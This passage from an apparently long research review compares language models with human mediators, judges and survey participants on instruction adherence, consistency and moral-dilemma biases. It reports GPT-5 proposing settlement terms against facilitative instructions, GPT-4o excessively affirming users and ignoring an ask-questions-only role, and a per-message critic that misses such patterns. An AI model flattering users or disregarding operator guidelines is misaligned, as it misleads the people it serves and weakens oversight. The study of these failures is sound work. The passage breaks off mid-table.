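Of the 59 pairs without a mediator, 27 (46%) reached a deal. A mediator who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore have had little to do in many of the disputes, although nobody could know in advance which ones. Both kinds of mediator still intervened six or seven times per dispute on average, so neither looks restrained. The model's average depends on the researchers' cut-off, and would have been lower with a cut-off of eight instead of seven. They chose seven because, in earlier tests on recorded disputes, that cut-off had produced more interventions in the disputes that ended in impasse.

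The bigger difference was in what the mediators said. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, including those where it stayed silent, compared with 7% for the novices. In one message, it offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would take down a review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates to their reviews. The novices' suggestions could be much vaguer. One novice told the parties that both would have to make some compromises, and the researchers counted this as a trade-off too. The gap in concrete proposals may therefore be even wider.

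Some novices did propose terms. One asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed at once but then lost patience over the buyer's review and the missing apology, and the buyer walked away.

Nothing in the instructions prohibited suggesting terms, so GPT-5 broke no explicit rule, though its message with two packages would have violated a guideline such as "do not propose the outcome". The instructions did tell mediators to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, and GPT-5 left them less to work out by suggesting trades at more than a third of its chances to speak. But Hale and Gratch also asked the mediators to help the parties find agreements that benefited both sides, and suggesting trades serves that aim. These two instructions conflicted, and GPT-5 went much further than the novices in following the second.

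Hale and Gratch conclude that models may "natively" lean towards evaluative mediation. That seems a fair description of GPT-5's behaviour here, but it doesn't follow that the novices were deliberately facilitative. They had good reason to suggest trades, since they could see both sides' points and stood to earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3 if the parties settled, with more for deals that captured more of the possible joint gain. Many may have complied with "let them resolve it themselves" only because they didn't spot any trades or didn't know how to propose them.

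Hale and Gratch could have run the same models with one more line in the prompt, telling them not to suggest terms. If the 38% had then fallen to almost nothing, that would suggest the evaluative style is a default that an operator can switch off. A rate that stayed high would suggest the models have trouble following instructions. Hale and Gratch also did not run the mediator twice on the same dispute, so the experiment does not show how consistently it would make the same suggestions.

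### Is suggesting terms better mediation?

A mediator can follow a guideline loosely and still serve the parties well. The model's trade-offs may have helped in disputes with more room for a trade. In those disputes, the parties tended to earn more points together with the model than with the novices, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). The measure counts a walk-away as zero, so it reflects both how often people settled and how good their deals were.

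Research on human mediators gives some reasons for caution. For the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation*, observers recorded what mediators did in real civil cases, surveyed the parties, and checked court records a year later. When mediators asked the parties for solutions, the parties were more likely to reach agreement and less likely to return to court. When mediators offered opinions or argued for their own solutions, the parties were no more or less likely to settle, but months later they were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say it was working. These are correlations, and mediators may offer more opinions in cases that are already going badly. Eisenberg and Walter's *What works in alternative dispute resolution* also found that eliciting the parties' solutions had the broadest range of benefits in small-claims cases. However, Eisenberg,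 Walter and their colleagues worked at Maryland institutions, including the Judiciary, so this may not be independent confirmation.

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), a wider review of 47 studies for an American Bar Association task force, is more favorable to mediators who make suggestions. Proposing or suggesting settlements generally either increased the settlement rate or made no difference, and its effects on the parties' relationships and their views of mediation were mixed. Asking the parties for their own ideas generally increased settlement, with no reported harm.

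Two of those studies are directly relevant to heated disputes like the one over the jersey, but their findings conflict. Lim and Carnevale found that a mediation style that included suggesting trade-offs was associated with more settlement when hostility was high and less when it was low. Hiltrop found the reverse in labour disputes, where suggestions were associated with more settlement when hostility was low and the sides were already close. It would be rash to predict from these findings whether GPT-5's habit would help a particular pair of angry people.

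Mediators disagree about whether a model should generate options. For *AI and Community Mediation*, Stephens (2025) convened six leaders of community mediation programmes in North Carolina and Maryland. Most thought a model could help generate options, but one asked whether parties would be as committed to a model's options as to their own, and another argued that only the parties should come up with ideas. A model's suggestion can also hinder negotiations. One of the 21 professional mediators interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) described a case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure, which became an anchor, and the talks stalled.

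On this evidence, GPT-5 followed the facilitative part of its instructions more loosely than the novices did, and it may have produced somewhat better deals where a good trade was available. Whether that counts as better mediation depends on what the parties wanted. A ready-made package may suit a buyer and seller who will never meet again, but neighbours may do better with terms they wrote themselves.

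Profess

ional mediators don't adhere perfectly either. Harmon-Darrow and Charkoudian (2021), in *Mediator approach and mediator behavior*, analysed 305 court-referred cases in Maryland and found that mediators' stated approach did not fully predict their behaviour. Garcia Ayala and colleagues report that business and small-claims mediators are more directive, while divorce and workplace mediators mostly stay facilitative. One workplace mediator told them, "Sometimes I'll break rules if it feels right". The novices' 7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained mediator would suggest terms under the same instructions, and an experienced business mediator might well come closer to the model's rate.

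### A model prepares one party

In March 2026, McLaughlin reported that no study had compared AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. Three months later, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus published one, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, but it covers only pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator helps one party prepare. Mediators often skip this step. In a survey they cite of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% held no substantive preparatory talks in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

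Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to a system built on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked to a professional human mediator. Each conversation lasted eight to ten minutes. The students rated their trust, confidence and preparedness on five-point scales before and after the conversation. They also rated how important each issue was to them.

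Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the model and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence that everyone would get a good outcome also rose in both. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side. The model more accurately estimated what the students cared about, with a typical error of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

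However, Bergen and Kraus classified 36.6% of the model's messages as affirming, compared with 18.9% of the professionals', and students often said the model was "too positive". Students' ratings of how important their issues were rose slightly after they talked to the model (+0.20 on average) and fell after they talked to a professional (−0.36). Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that affirmation entrenches people in their positions, while the professionals made students more flexible.

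That explanation is plausible but far from established. With 20 and 18 participants, a few people could move either average, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. The model and the professionals must also have differed in many ways besides how often they affirmed students. A higher rating might even mean that a student had worked out what mattered to them, which is one purpose of preparation. Nobody went on to negotiate, so there is no way to check whether students with higher ratings would have been harder to bargain with.

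The count of affirmations may also be incomplete. GPT-4o flagged the affirming messages, and a human coder removed the false positives but did not add messages that GPT-4o had missed. If GPT-4o missed some kinds of affirmation more often than others, such as the professionals' more indirect encouragement, the true gap could be narrower than the reported one.

Some affirmation may also be good practice. Wissler's review found that building trust, expressing empathy and praising the parties generally either increased settlement or had no effect. Private meetings before mediation increased settlement and reduced later conflict when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or did harm when mediators used them to push settlement proposals. The effect of affirmation probably depends on whether the mediator affirms the person or the person's demands. A single affirmation rate combines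 statements like "It's good that you want to sort this out", which build trust, with statements like "you're right to insist on no guests", which harden a position.

### What the prompt asked for

Bergen and Kraus published their prompts, so readers can check how much of the model's behaviour went against its instructions. They told GPT-4o that its role was "strictly to ask questions", and that it should avoid suggesting specific outcomes and must not offer solutions. They also asked it to be empathetic and to welcome the participant warmly. For the last of the conversation's eight phases, the prompt reads "Affirm progress, offer reassurance, invite final questions". A model that praised a student at the end of a session was therefore following its instructions, and the first version of the prompt did not limit affirmation in earlier phases.

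Bergen and Kraus revised the prompt for a second study with 22 students. They told the model not to affirm the student's beliefs excessively, and to affirm only responses that would help in the negotiation. They also asked it to push back when productive, challenge vague answers and test whether the student's expectations were realistic. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate in the first study.

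The revised prompt kept the instruction to affirm progress and reassure the student. If the model followed that instruction as often as before, it can account for at most 16.8 of the original 36.6 points. More than half of the affirmation in the first study would then have come from GPT-4o's default behavior or from the general request for warmth. This is a rough estimate, because the new lines may also have weakened the effect of the old instruction. It suggests that the model affirmed people well beyond what the prompt asked for, and that a few plain sentences were enough to change this.

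The ban on offering solutions is the closest rule in either experiment to "do not propose the outcome", but the researchers did not count how often the model broke it. They give one sample exchange, which they describe as typical. A student says they don't want to dust or vacuum. The model calls this a reasonable preference and advises pairing it with a chore the student is willing to do. The student then worries about seeming lazy, and the model recommends raising that concern openly with the roommates. The advice is sensible and doesn't propose a settlement, but the model doesn't ask a question in either reply. If the exchange is typical, GPT-4o often ignored the instruction that its role was strictly to ask questions.

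The professionals' 18.9% can't be used to measure adherence either, because Bergen and Kraus do not say what guidelines the professionals received. It is how often trained people affirmed when they worked in their own way, while the model's 16.8% came after an explicit request to hold back. A fair test of adherence would give both the same instructions, as Hale and Gratch largely did.

### Why checking each message misses a pattern

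The system included a safeguard, a separate GPT-4o module that Bergen and Kraus call the critic, which checked each draft message before it went to the student. In the first study, the critic either approved a draft or rejected it with a reason, so that the module talking to the student could rewrite it. Grounds for rejection included writing more than three sentences, asking more than one question, repeating an earlier phrase and skipping a topic. The approval criteria included not being "purely validating", but being purely validating was not listed as a ground for rejection. The critic rejected 2.6% of messages.

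In the second study, Bergen and Kraus let the critic also reject messages that only validated the student or accepted a vague answer, and issue warnings for minor faults. The figure rose from 2.6% to 22.2%. They describe the 22.2% in one place as the share of messages rejected and in another as the share in which the critic intervened. If it includes warnings, the two figures aren't comparable. Some of the increase may also be unrelated to affirmation, because the critic could warn about a clumsy change of topic or a weak question.

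A critic like the one in the first study can approve every message and still let through too much affirmation. Suppose a student asks for quiet after nine, and the model replies that this is a fair thing to want and asks how flexible the student could be at weekends. The message is short, polite and useful, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it. But if the model opens a third of its messages that way, it affirms too much. "Don't affirm too much" applies to the whole conversation, so reviewers can't score adherence to it one message at a time.

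Bergen and Kraus rightly recommend tracking affirmation across the session, but this may not be enough. Suppose a mediator sends 12 messages in a session, each with the same independent chance of being affirming, and an alarm goes off when four or more are. At the professionals' rate of 18.9%, the alarm would go off in about 18% of sessions, even though these are ordinary. At the model's original rate of 36.6%, it would miss about 30% of sessions. An operator would have to pool many sessions to see the pattern clearly, and by then many users would already have had their conversations.

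The experiment can't show how much the critic contributed to the improvement, because Bergen and Kraus changed both modules' prompts at once. They think the instructions to the module that talks to the student mattered more than the filtering. To test this, they would need to try each change separately.

Bergen and Kraus also did not assign students at random to the two versions of the system. The second group came from the same university but took part in a separate study, and its members may have differed in ways that affected the conversations. Their confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in their trust in the mediator, from 3.00 to 3.41, was not significant. This could be a result of less praise, as Bergen and Kraus suggest, or of a small sample. They reduced affirmation because of entrenchment, but they report no ratings of issue importance for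 the second group, so it remains unknown whether the reduction made anyone more flexible.

### Trained mediators and newer models

Neither experiment had a trained mediator and a model handle the same live dispute. Hale and Gratch write that a model would need testing against trained mediators before anyone relies on it in high-stakes professional settings. Bergen and Kraus used professionals, but their experiment stopped before the parties met. All their outcomes were ratings the students gave right after the session, except for the affirmation counts and the error in guessing preferences. They plan to have the system prepare every party to a dispute and then study how its reports help a human mediator in the joint session.

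The models are also dated. GPT-4o was already old when Bergen and Kraus published, and Hale and Gratch used versions of GPT-5 from August 2025. A newer model might follow "let them resolve it themselves" more closely, or it might be better at spotting trades and suggest even more of them.

The best evidence on newer models comes from automated tests rather than live parties. *SoCRATES* compared eight leading models as mediators in scenarios built from real conflicts in eight areas of life. The best model closed only about a third of the gap in consensus that remained without a mediator. Performance varied sharply with factors such as the parties' emotional reactivity, their cultural identity and how many there were. The jersey dispute covers very little of that range, because it involved one buyer, one seller and American participants.

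## Following legal rules: models compared with judges

Researchers have given sitting judges and language models the same case under the same stated rule, a comparison they have not yet made for mediation. The experiment fixes the correct result in advance, so adherence can be measured by counting how often judges and models reach it.

A model that does well as a judge may still give bad advice, because judges do a different job from mediators and advisers. A mediator leaves the outcome to the parties and an adviser takes one party's side, but a judge imposes a decision on both. The judge can't refuse a case for being too hard, and must apply law made by a legislature or a higher court. A judge also reads both sides' arguments, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to sue usually gives only their own, which leaves more room for sycophancy.

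### The accident experiment

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages in an invented case. A woman was severely injured in a car accident while her friend was driving. An earlier judge had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Before deciding, the judges read the earlier judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the cited cases and statutes.

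The correct choice of law depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann read the South Dakota precedents as favoring the state where both parties lived at the time. They always put the accident in one state and the parties' homes in the other, so the rule and the standard gave opposite answers.

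The researchers varied the court's location, the accident's location and which party deserved more sympathy (a paramedic versus a drug dealer, for example). This 2×2×2 design produced eight versions of the case, and each judge saw one.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents, word for word, to GPT-5, which was then OpenAI's latest model. They ran it 25 times on each version, or 200 times in all.

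| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

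GPT-5 was correct every time, while the judges were correct 52% of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older models did worse: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each.

GPT-5 might have learned the answers to the original experiment from its training data. Posner and Saran checked this by asking it which academic project the documents came from. It never named the right one, and several times it confidently credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

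### Where the judges went wrong

If the judges had strictly applied the law, 46% of them would have applied the Kansas cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that the others may have been trying to do justice. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have removed two-thirds of her award. Many judges dislike such caps, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) also reports some evidence of bias towards plaintiffs in real vehicle-accident cases. A judge can believe that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation, so favouring full compensation is different from sympathy for a party.

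Judges applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law required it (32%) and in 10 of the 33 where it did not (30%). As a group, their choices hardly depended on the law. They were right about 52% of the time, the same rate expected of a judge who ignored the documents and applied the cap at random 31% of the time.

But dislike of the cap doesn't explain the ten judges who imposed it on Parker when the law entitled her to the full award. Many judges seem to have made a mistake about where the parties lived. The standard concerns where they lived at the time of the accident, and Rodgers moved to South Dakota afterwards. Yet 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the standard wrote that the parties lived in different states. This error was about as common among those who wrongly imposed the cap (5 of 9) as among those who wrongly avoided it (9 of 17), so it looks like confusion and not a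 pretext for generosity. The two judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's rule did so more deliberately, both invoking a "public policy exception".

GPT-4o made the same mistake about the move. All 21 of its errors came in South Dakota cases where the standard called for the cap. It relied on the parties' later homes in 12 of them, and in seven it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason to choose Nebraska law. No judge who made the same wrong choice mentioned the cap.

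### The war-crimes experiment

Posner and Saran had started with a more dramatic case, taken from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). That study gave 31 federal judges an appeal modelled on a real prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

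Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. The judges never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, so anyone scoring their adherence from those reasons would have thought they were ignoring it.

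Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, who, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that GPT-4o did the same in 100 runs. The contrast with the judges was sharpest when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Croat. GPT-4o then upheld the conviction every time, the students 91% of the time, and the judges 40% of the time.

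Posner and Saran then repeated the test 14 times with other models or temperature settings. In 12 of these repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though they could still be far from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60.

The newer results also weaken the claim that models ignore sympathy. In four of the eight repeats in which a model read the full documents, the defendant's character made a difference, once in the opposite direction from the judges. GPT-4o had read only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the originals were too long for it. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have left out the sympathetic details, but differences between the models seem a likelier explanation. By Posner and Saran's own account, those details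 appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to consider the defendant's character, it often mentioned his remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for following the precedent. Yet it could predict that some of the fictional judges in a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller would reverse on moral or practical grounds.

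The defendant's character influenced GPT-4o after only one change of role, when the model was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It then responded to the defendant's character about as strongly as the judges had. Posner and Saran present this as bringing the model closer to the judges, but they also report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

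### What a perfect score measures

GPT-5's 200 runs are more like repeated answers from one individual than answers from 200 judges, as Posner and Saran accept. The 25 runs on each version show that GPT-5 almost always gave the same answer when it was given the same file, and the eight versions show that its answers were correct across small variations of one case. If the runs were independent, the results would rule out an error rate above about 1.5% on these files. Even then, they couldn't be used to estimate the error rate on other cases.

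A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard 100% of the time and Wyoming's rule 0% of the time, because it always applied the law of the parties' home state. A tester who used only the South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. If a court relied on such a model, every Wyoming litigant would face the same error, whereas the human judges' errors at least varied from one judge to the next.

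The judges each decided only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would have repeated themselves. GPT-4o did not always do so in the war-crimes case. Posner and Saran reran its 100 decisions with the same seeds, numbers that are supposed to make a model's random choices repeat, and 24 of the verdicts changed. The overall pattern stayed the same. Carissa Chen found similar instability over time in more than 800,000 queries about legal interpretation, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*

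A more serious difficulty is that the "correct" answer under South Dakota's standard is open to dispute. The standard lists several connections to weigh, including where the injury and the conduct occurred, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. An official comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to have the strongest connection on damages, and the court applied the law of the shared home in both South Dakota cases in the file. But "likely" allows exceptions, and one judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision was an error, though they kept the original scoring.

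Without the South Dakota cases, the judges' adherence rises to 77%, since 10 of the 13 who worked under Wyoming's rule were correct. GPT-5 still did better, but with only 13 judges, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 95%. Small numbers may also explain why the researchers changed how they described their findings. In a working paper with the same title, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they called the evidence weak at best.

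The comparison of rules with standards has another flaw, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. Wyoming and South Dakota differ in the content of their law as well as its form. A judge who thinks the place of the accident should settle the matter would seem to follow the law in Wyoming and disregard it in South Dakota, even if the form of the law made no difference. In their own summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the researchers say that judges in the South Dakota cases tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. The tendency was slight (26 of 48). To separate form from content, an experiment would also need a rule that favours the parties' home state and a standard that favours the place of the accident.

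### Is departing from the rule a mistake?

Lawyers who defend formalism would say GPT-5 did what a judge should do. Legal realists hold that judges also consider fairness and consequences, and often should. Legislators can't foresee every case, so a judge who never bends a rule will sometimes produce an outcome nobody wanted. On this view, human judges' apparent inconsistency helps the law develop and keeps it acceptable to the public.

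Posner and Saran lean towards the realists and emphasize the models' resemblance to law students. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" in published opinions, where judges present their decisions as straightforward applications of law. The war-crimes judges fit this account, since they gave legal reasons for decisions that evidently depended on something else.

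The argument from students is weaker than it sounds. Most people would prefer an experienced judge to a student because experience helps with running a trial, assessing witnesses and handling lawyers. The experiment tested none of these skills, so students could be right to disregard a defendant's charm even if they would be worse judges overall.

A formalist can also cite bail decisions, in which New York law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will flee. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran discuss a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a statistical model to predict flight and estimated that it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model did better partly because many judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge, which the law did not allow. Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity, and that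 even these judges may have been keeping the system acceptable to the public.

The realist defence works for only some of the departures in the accident case. It could justify a judge's decision that a badly injured woman deserved full compensation, but not misreading the date that mattered or cutting Parker's award when the law gave her all of it. The 52% therefore includes both plain error and what may be good judgement, and the experiment was too small to show how much of each.

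Judges can also follow a rule while objecting to it. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge who discusses the war-crimes study in Norton and Rapoport (2025), says where the law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers in advance and suggests they settle. A model could do much the same by applying its guideline and telling the user that the result seems unfair.

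### Instructions in moral dilemmas

GPT-5 found its rule in the legal documents, but an operator who writes a guideline into a prompt wants to know whether a model will apply a principle it would not have chosen itself. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), a discussion paper published in Bonn, tested this with 41 moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it, which kills one person instead.

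The researchers gave three OpenAI models a set of dilemmas, with either no principle to follow or one of three. The deontological instruction made human dignity absolute and prohibited trading lives, however many could be saved. The utilitarian instruction favoured saving as many lives as possible. The balancing instruction made dignity a "flexible boundary" and allowed the number of lives saved to count. The researchers ran each dilemma at least 25 times per model and instruction, and recorded how often the model sacrificed the few to save the many.

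| Model | No instruction | Deontological | Balancing | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the deontological instruction, and its obedience varied from one dilemma to the next. It pulled the lever every time despite the ban on trading lives. Yet under the same instruction, it always refused to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It also consistently chose to let a surgeon kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. (For some dilemmas, the researchers had added a closing line such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients", which may have made the surgeon's choice look more like the first dilemma.)

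The oldest model, GPT-3.5, abstained in 69% of cases under the deontological instruction and 80% under the balancing one. Abstaining would be a failure of duty for a judge, but it matters less in an adviser because it can at least alert the user that the question is hard.

o3-mini, the newest of the three models, obeyed the ban on trading lives far more reliably than the other two. But when told to balance the two principles, it made almost the same choices as with no instruction, and Engel and colleagues conclude that it was unwilling to balance them.

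Their figures don't establish that. A model might weigh dignity against five lives and decide that the five should live, which would comply with the instruction. It might also have been balancing the two all along, in which case the instruction would change little. Some results suggest this. Under the balancing instruction, o3-mini pulled the lever 96% of the time but left the healthy patient alone 76% of the time. Both choices involved five lives against one, so something other than the number of lives must have affected its answer.

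### Rules and principles that need weighing

The ban on trading lives, like Wyoming's rule, allows only one answer once the facts are clear, so a researcher can score adherence from the verdict alone. The guideline "do not propose the outcome" works the same way. A principle that the decision-maker must weigh against others, such as "be fair to both sides", may allow several answers, so two advisers can disagree without either breaking it. An adviser can also give the same answer every time without weighing anything.

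GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence about the first kind of guideline but poor evidence about the second. GPT-5 did apply a standard in the South Dakota cases, but the researchers had treated that standard as having one correct answer. Like the judges, two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, followed the Wyoming rule more often than the standard.

To test how a model weighs considerations, researchers need to compare its answers across cases. An adviser's answer should be able to change when a relevant fact changes, such as how many people a choice would save, but should stay the same when only the presentation changes. In constitutional law, where questions are often open-ended, Coan and Surden (2025) found that models' answers shifted with the framing of the question and with counterarguments. The shifts with framing fail this test, though a good counterargument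 may justify a different answer.

Operators could also narrow a vague principle by adding examples of decided cases. Courts do this through precedent, and Klerman and Spamann argue that South Dakota's broad standard had "morphed into a rule" this way. Engel and colleagues gave their models no examples of decided dilemmas, so it is unknown whether a few would have changed how o3-mini balanced the competing considerations.

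## Tests that repeat or reword the same question

If a guideline allows only one answer to a question, an adviser that gives two different answers must have broken it at least once. Researchers can therefore repeat or reword a question and treat contradictory answers as a warning sign, even if they don't know the right answer.

A model can answer an identical question differently because of sampling, rounding, differences between servers, or changes the company has made to the model or the software around it. Rewording can also affect the answer by changing the order or labels of the options, whether "yes" means acting or refraining, or who tells the story. Because a reworded question is also a second run, researchers need to know how often a model contradicts itself on identical questions before they can attribute a different answer to the wording.

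### Repeating legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 hard questions from American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. For each question, the researchers asked three models 20 times, at temperature 0, which party should win. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

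The models contradict themselves less often than these figures suggest. A model that picks the less usual winner one time in 20 has a 64% chance of counting as unstable after 20 runs, yet two of its answers would agree about 90% of the time. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers. Even if Gemini had split ten to ten on every unstable question, two of its runs on a randomly chosen question would have agreed about 73% of the time.

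A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question, for example, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models' answers to this vague question varied between runs. This result is compatible with GPT-5's uniform rulings in the accident case, because the researchers treated that case file as having one correct answer. Nobody asked the appeal judges to decide their cases a second time, so it is unknown whether they would have been more consistent.

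The most stable model was not the most accurate. Claude 3.5 agreed with the real court 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, while Gemini, at 46.4%, did worse than chance. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have favoured one side in some questions, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. All three models have since been superseded.

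National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a larger test, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each ran a thousand times on each task, for 12,000 runs in total. The models' consistency depended heavily on the kind of task. Newer models have replaced these four as well.

| Task | Consistency on simpler versions | Consistency on complex versions |
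|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | below 26% |

The author counted answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so a score of 17% doesn't mean the model kept changing its conclusion. The complex tasks also had more parts. If a task has five parts and each independently comes out the same way 90% of the time, all five will match only 59% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the number of parts rather than greater confusion about the law. The author's advice to ask one thing at a time is sensible either way.

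The problem persists in newer legal tests. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a test in which a model listed the legal issues in a set of judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The model listed 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, but only 63 appeared in both. A lawyer who relied on one run could miss an issue that the other would have raised, which would matter even if every verdict stayed the same.

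### Repeating moral questions, and changes in the model

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent three models thousands of prompts about moral dilemmas, then sent the identical prompts again days or weeks later. Both runs used a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. The people who chose between kidney patients repeated their answers 82 to 90% of the time on controversial scenarios, so the two Claude models look steadier than people and Luna about as steady. But the dilemmas were different, and a set with more easy questions would raise anyone's score.

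A system can also change unnoticed between tests run several weeks apart. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the same name and, according to its developer's documentation, the same weights (the numbers set by training). Yet its tendency to choose options based on their position in the list roughly halved, and it began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. The effect of changing "approve" to "oppose" stayed the same to three decimal places. The software around a model can change without notice, so an operator can't assume that a guideline check from spring still holds in autumn.

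Huang also asked models to rate the dilemmas on numerical scales, using many logically equivalent questions. In the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation between these versions came from the wording and about 10% from chance. Rewording therefore produces inconsistency that follows patterns. The National Law Review author says people's inconsistency follows patterns while models' inconsistency is random noise. That description of models may be true when the same question is repeated.

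### The bias towards doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and with 490 people in a second study. In both studies, the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

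The second study also showed that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have, so rewording a question could reverse the decision. Suppose the carpet cleaner asks a chatbot, "Should I drop my claim?" and it answers "no". If it would also answer "no" to "Should I go on with my claim?", he has learned nothing, but he might never notice if he asks only once. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all long superseded.

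Cheung and colleagues measured the bias towards inaction with only 13 pairs of scenarios. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 pairs and tested 13 models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and is with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. The first version says the friend is waiting for instructions, and asks whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and a model that opposes the killing should answer "no" and then "yes". If a model answers "no" both times, the driver does nothing in either version, although the deer is killed only in the second.

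| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
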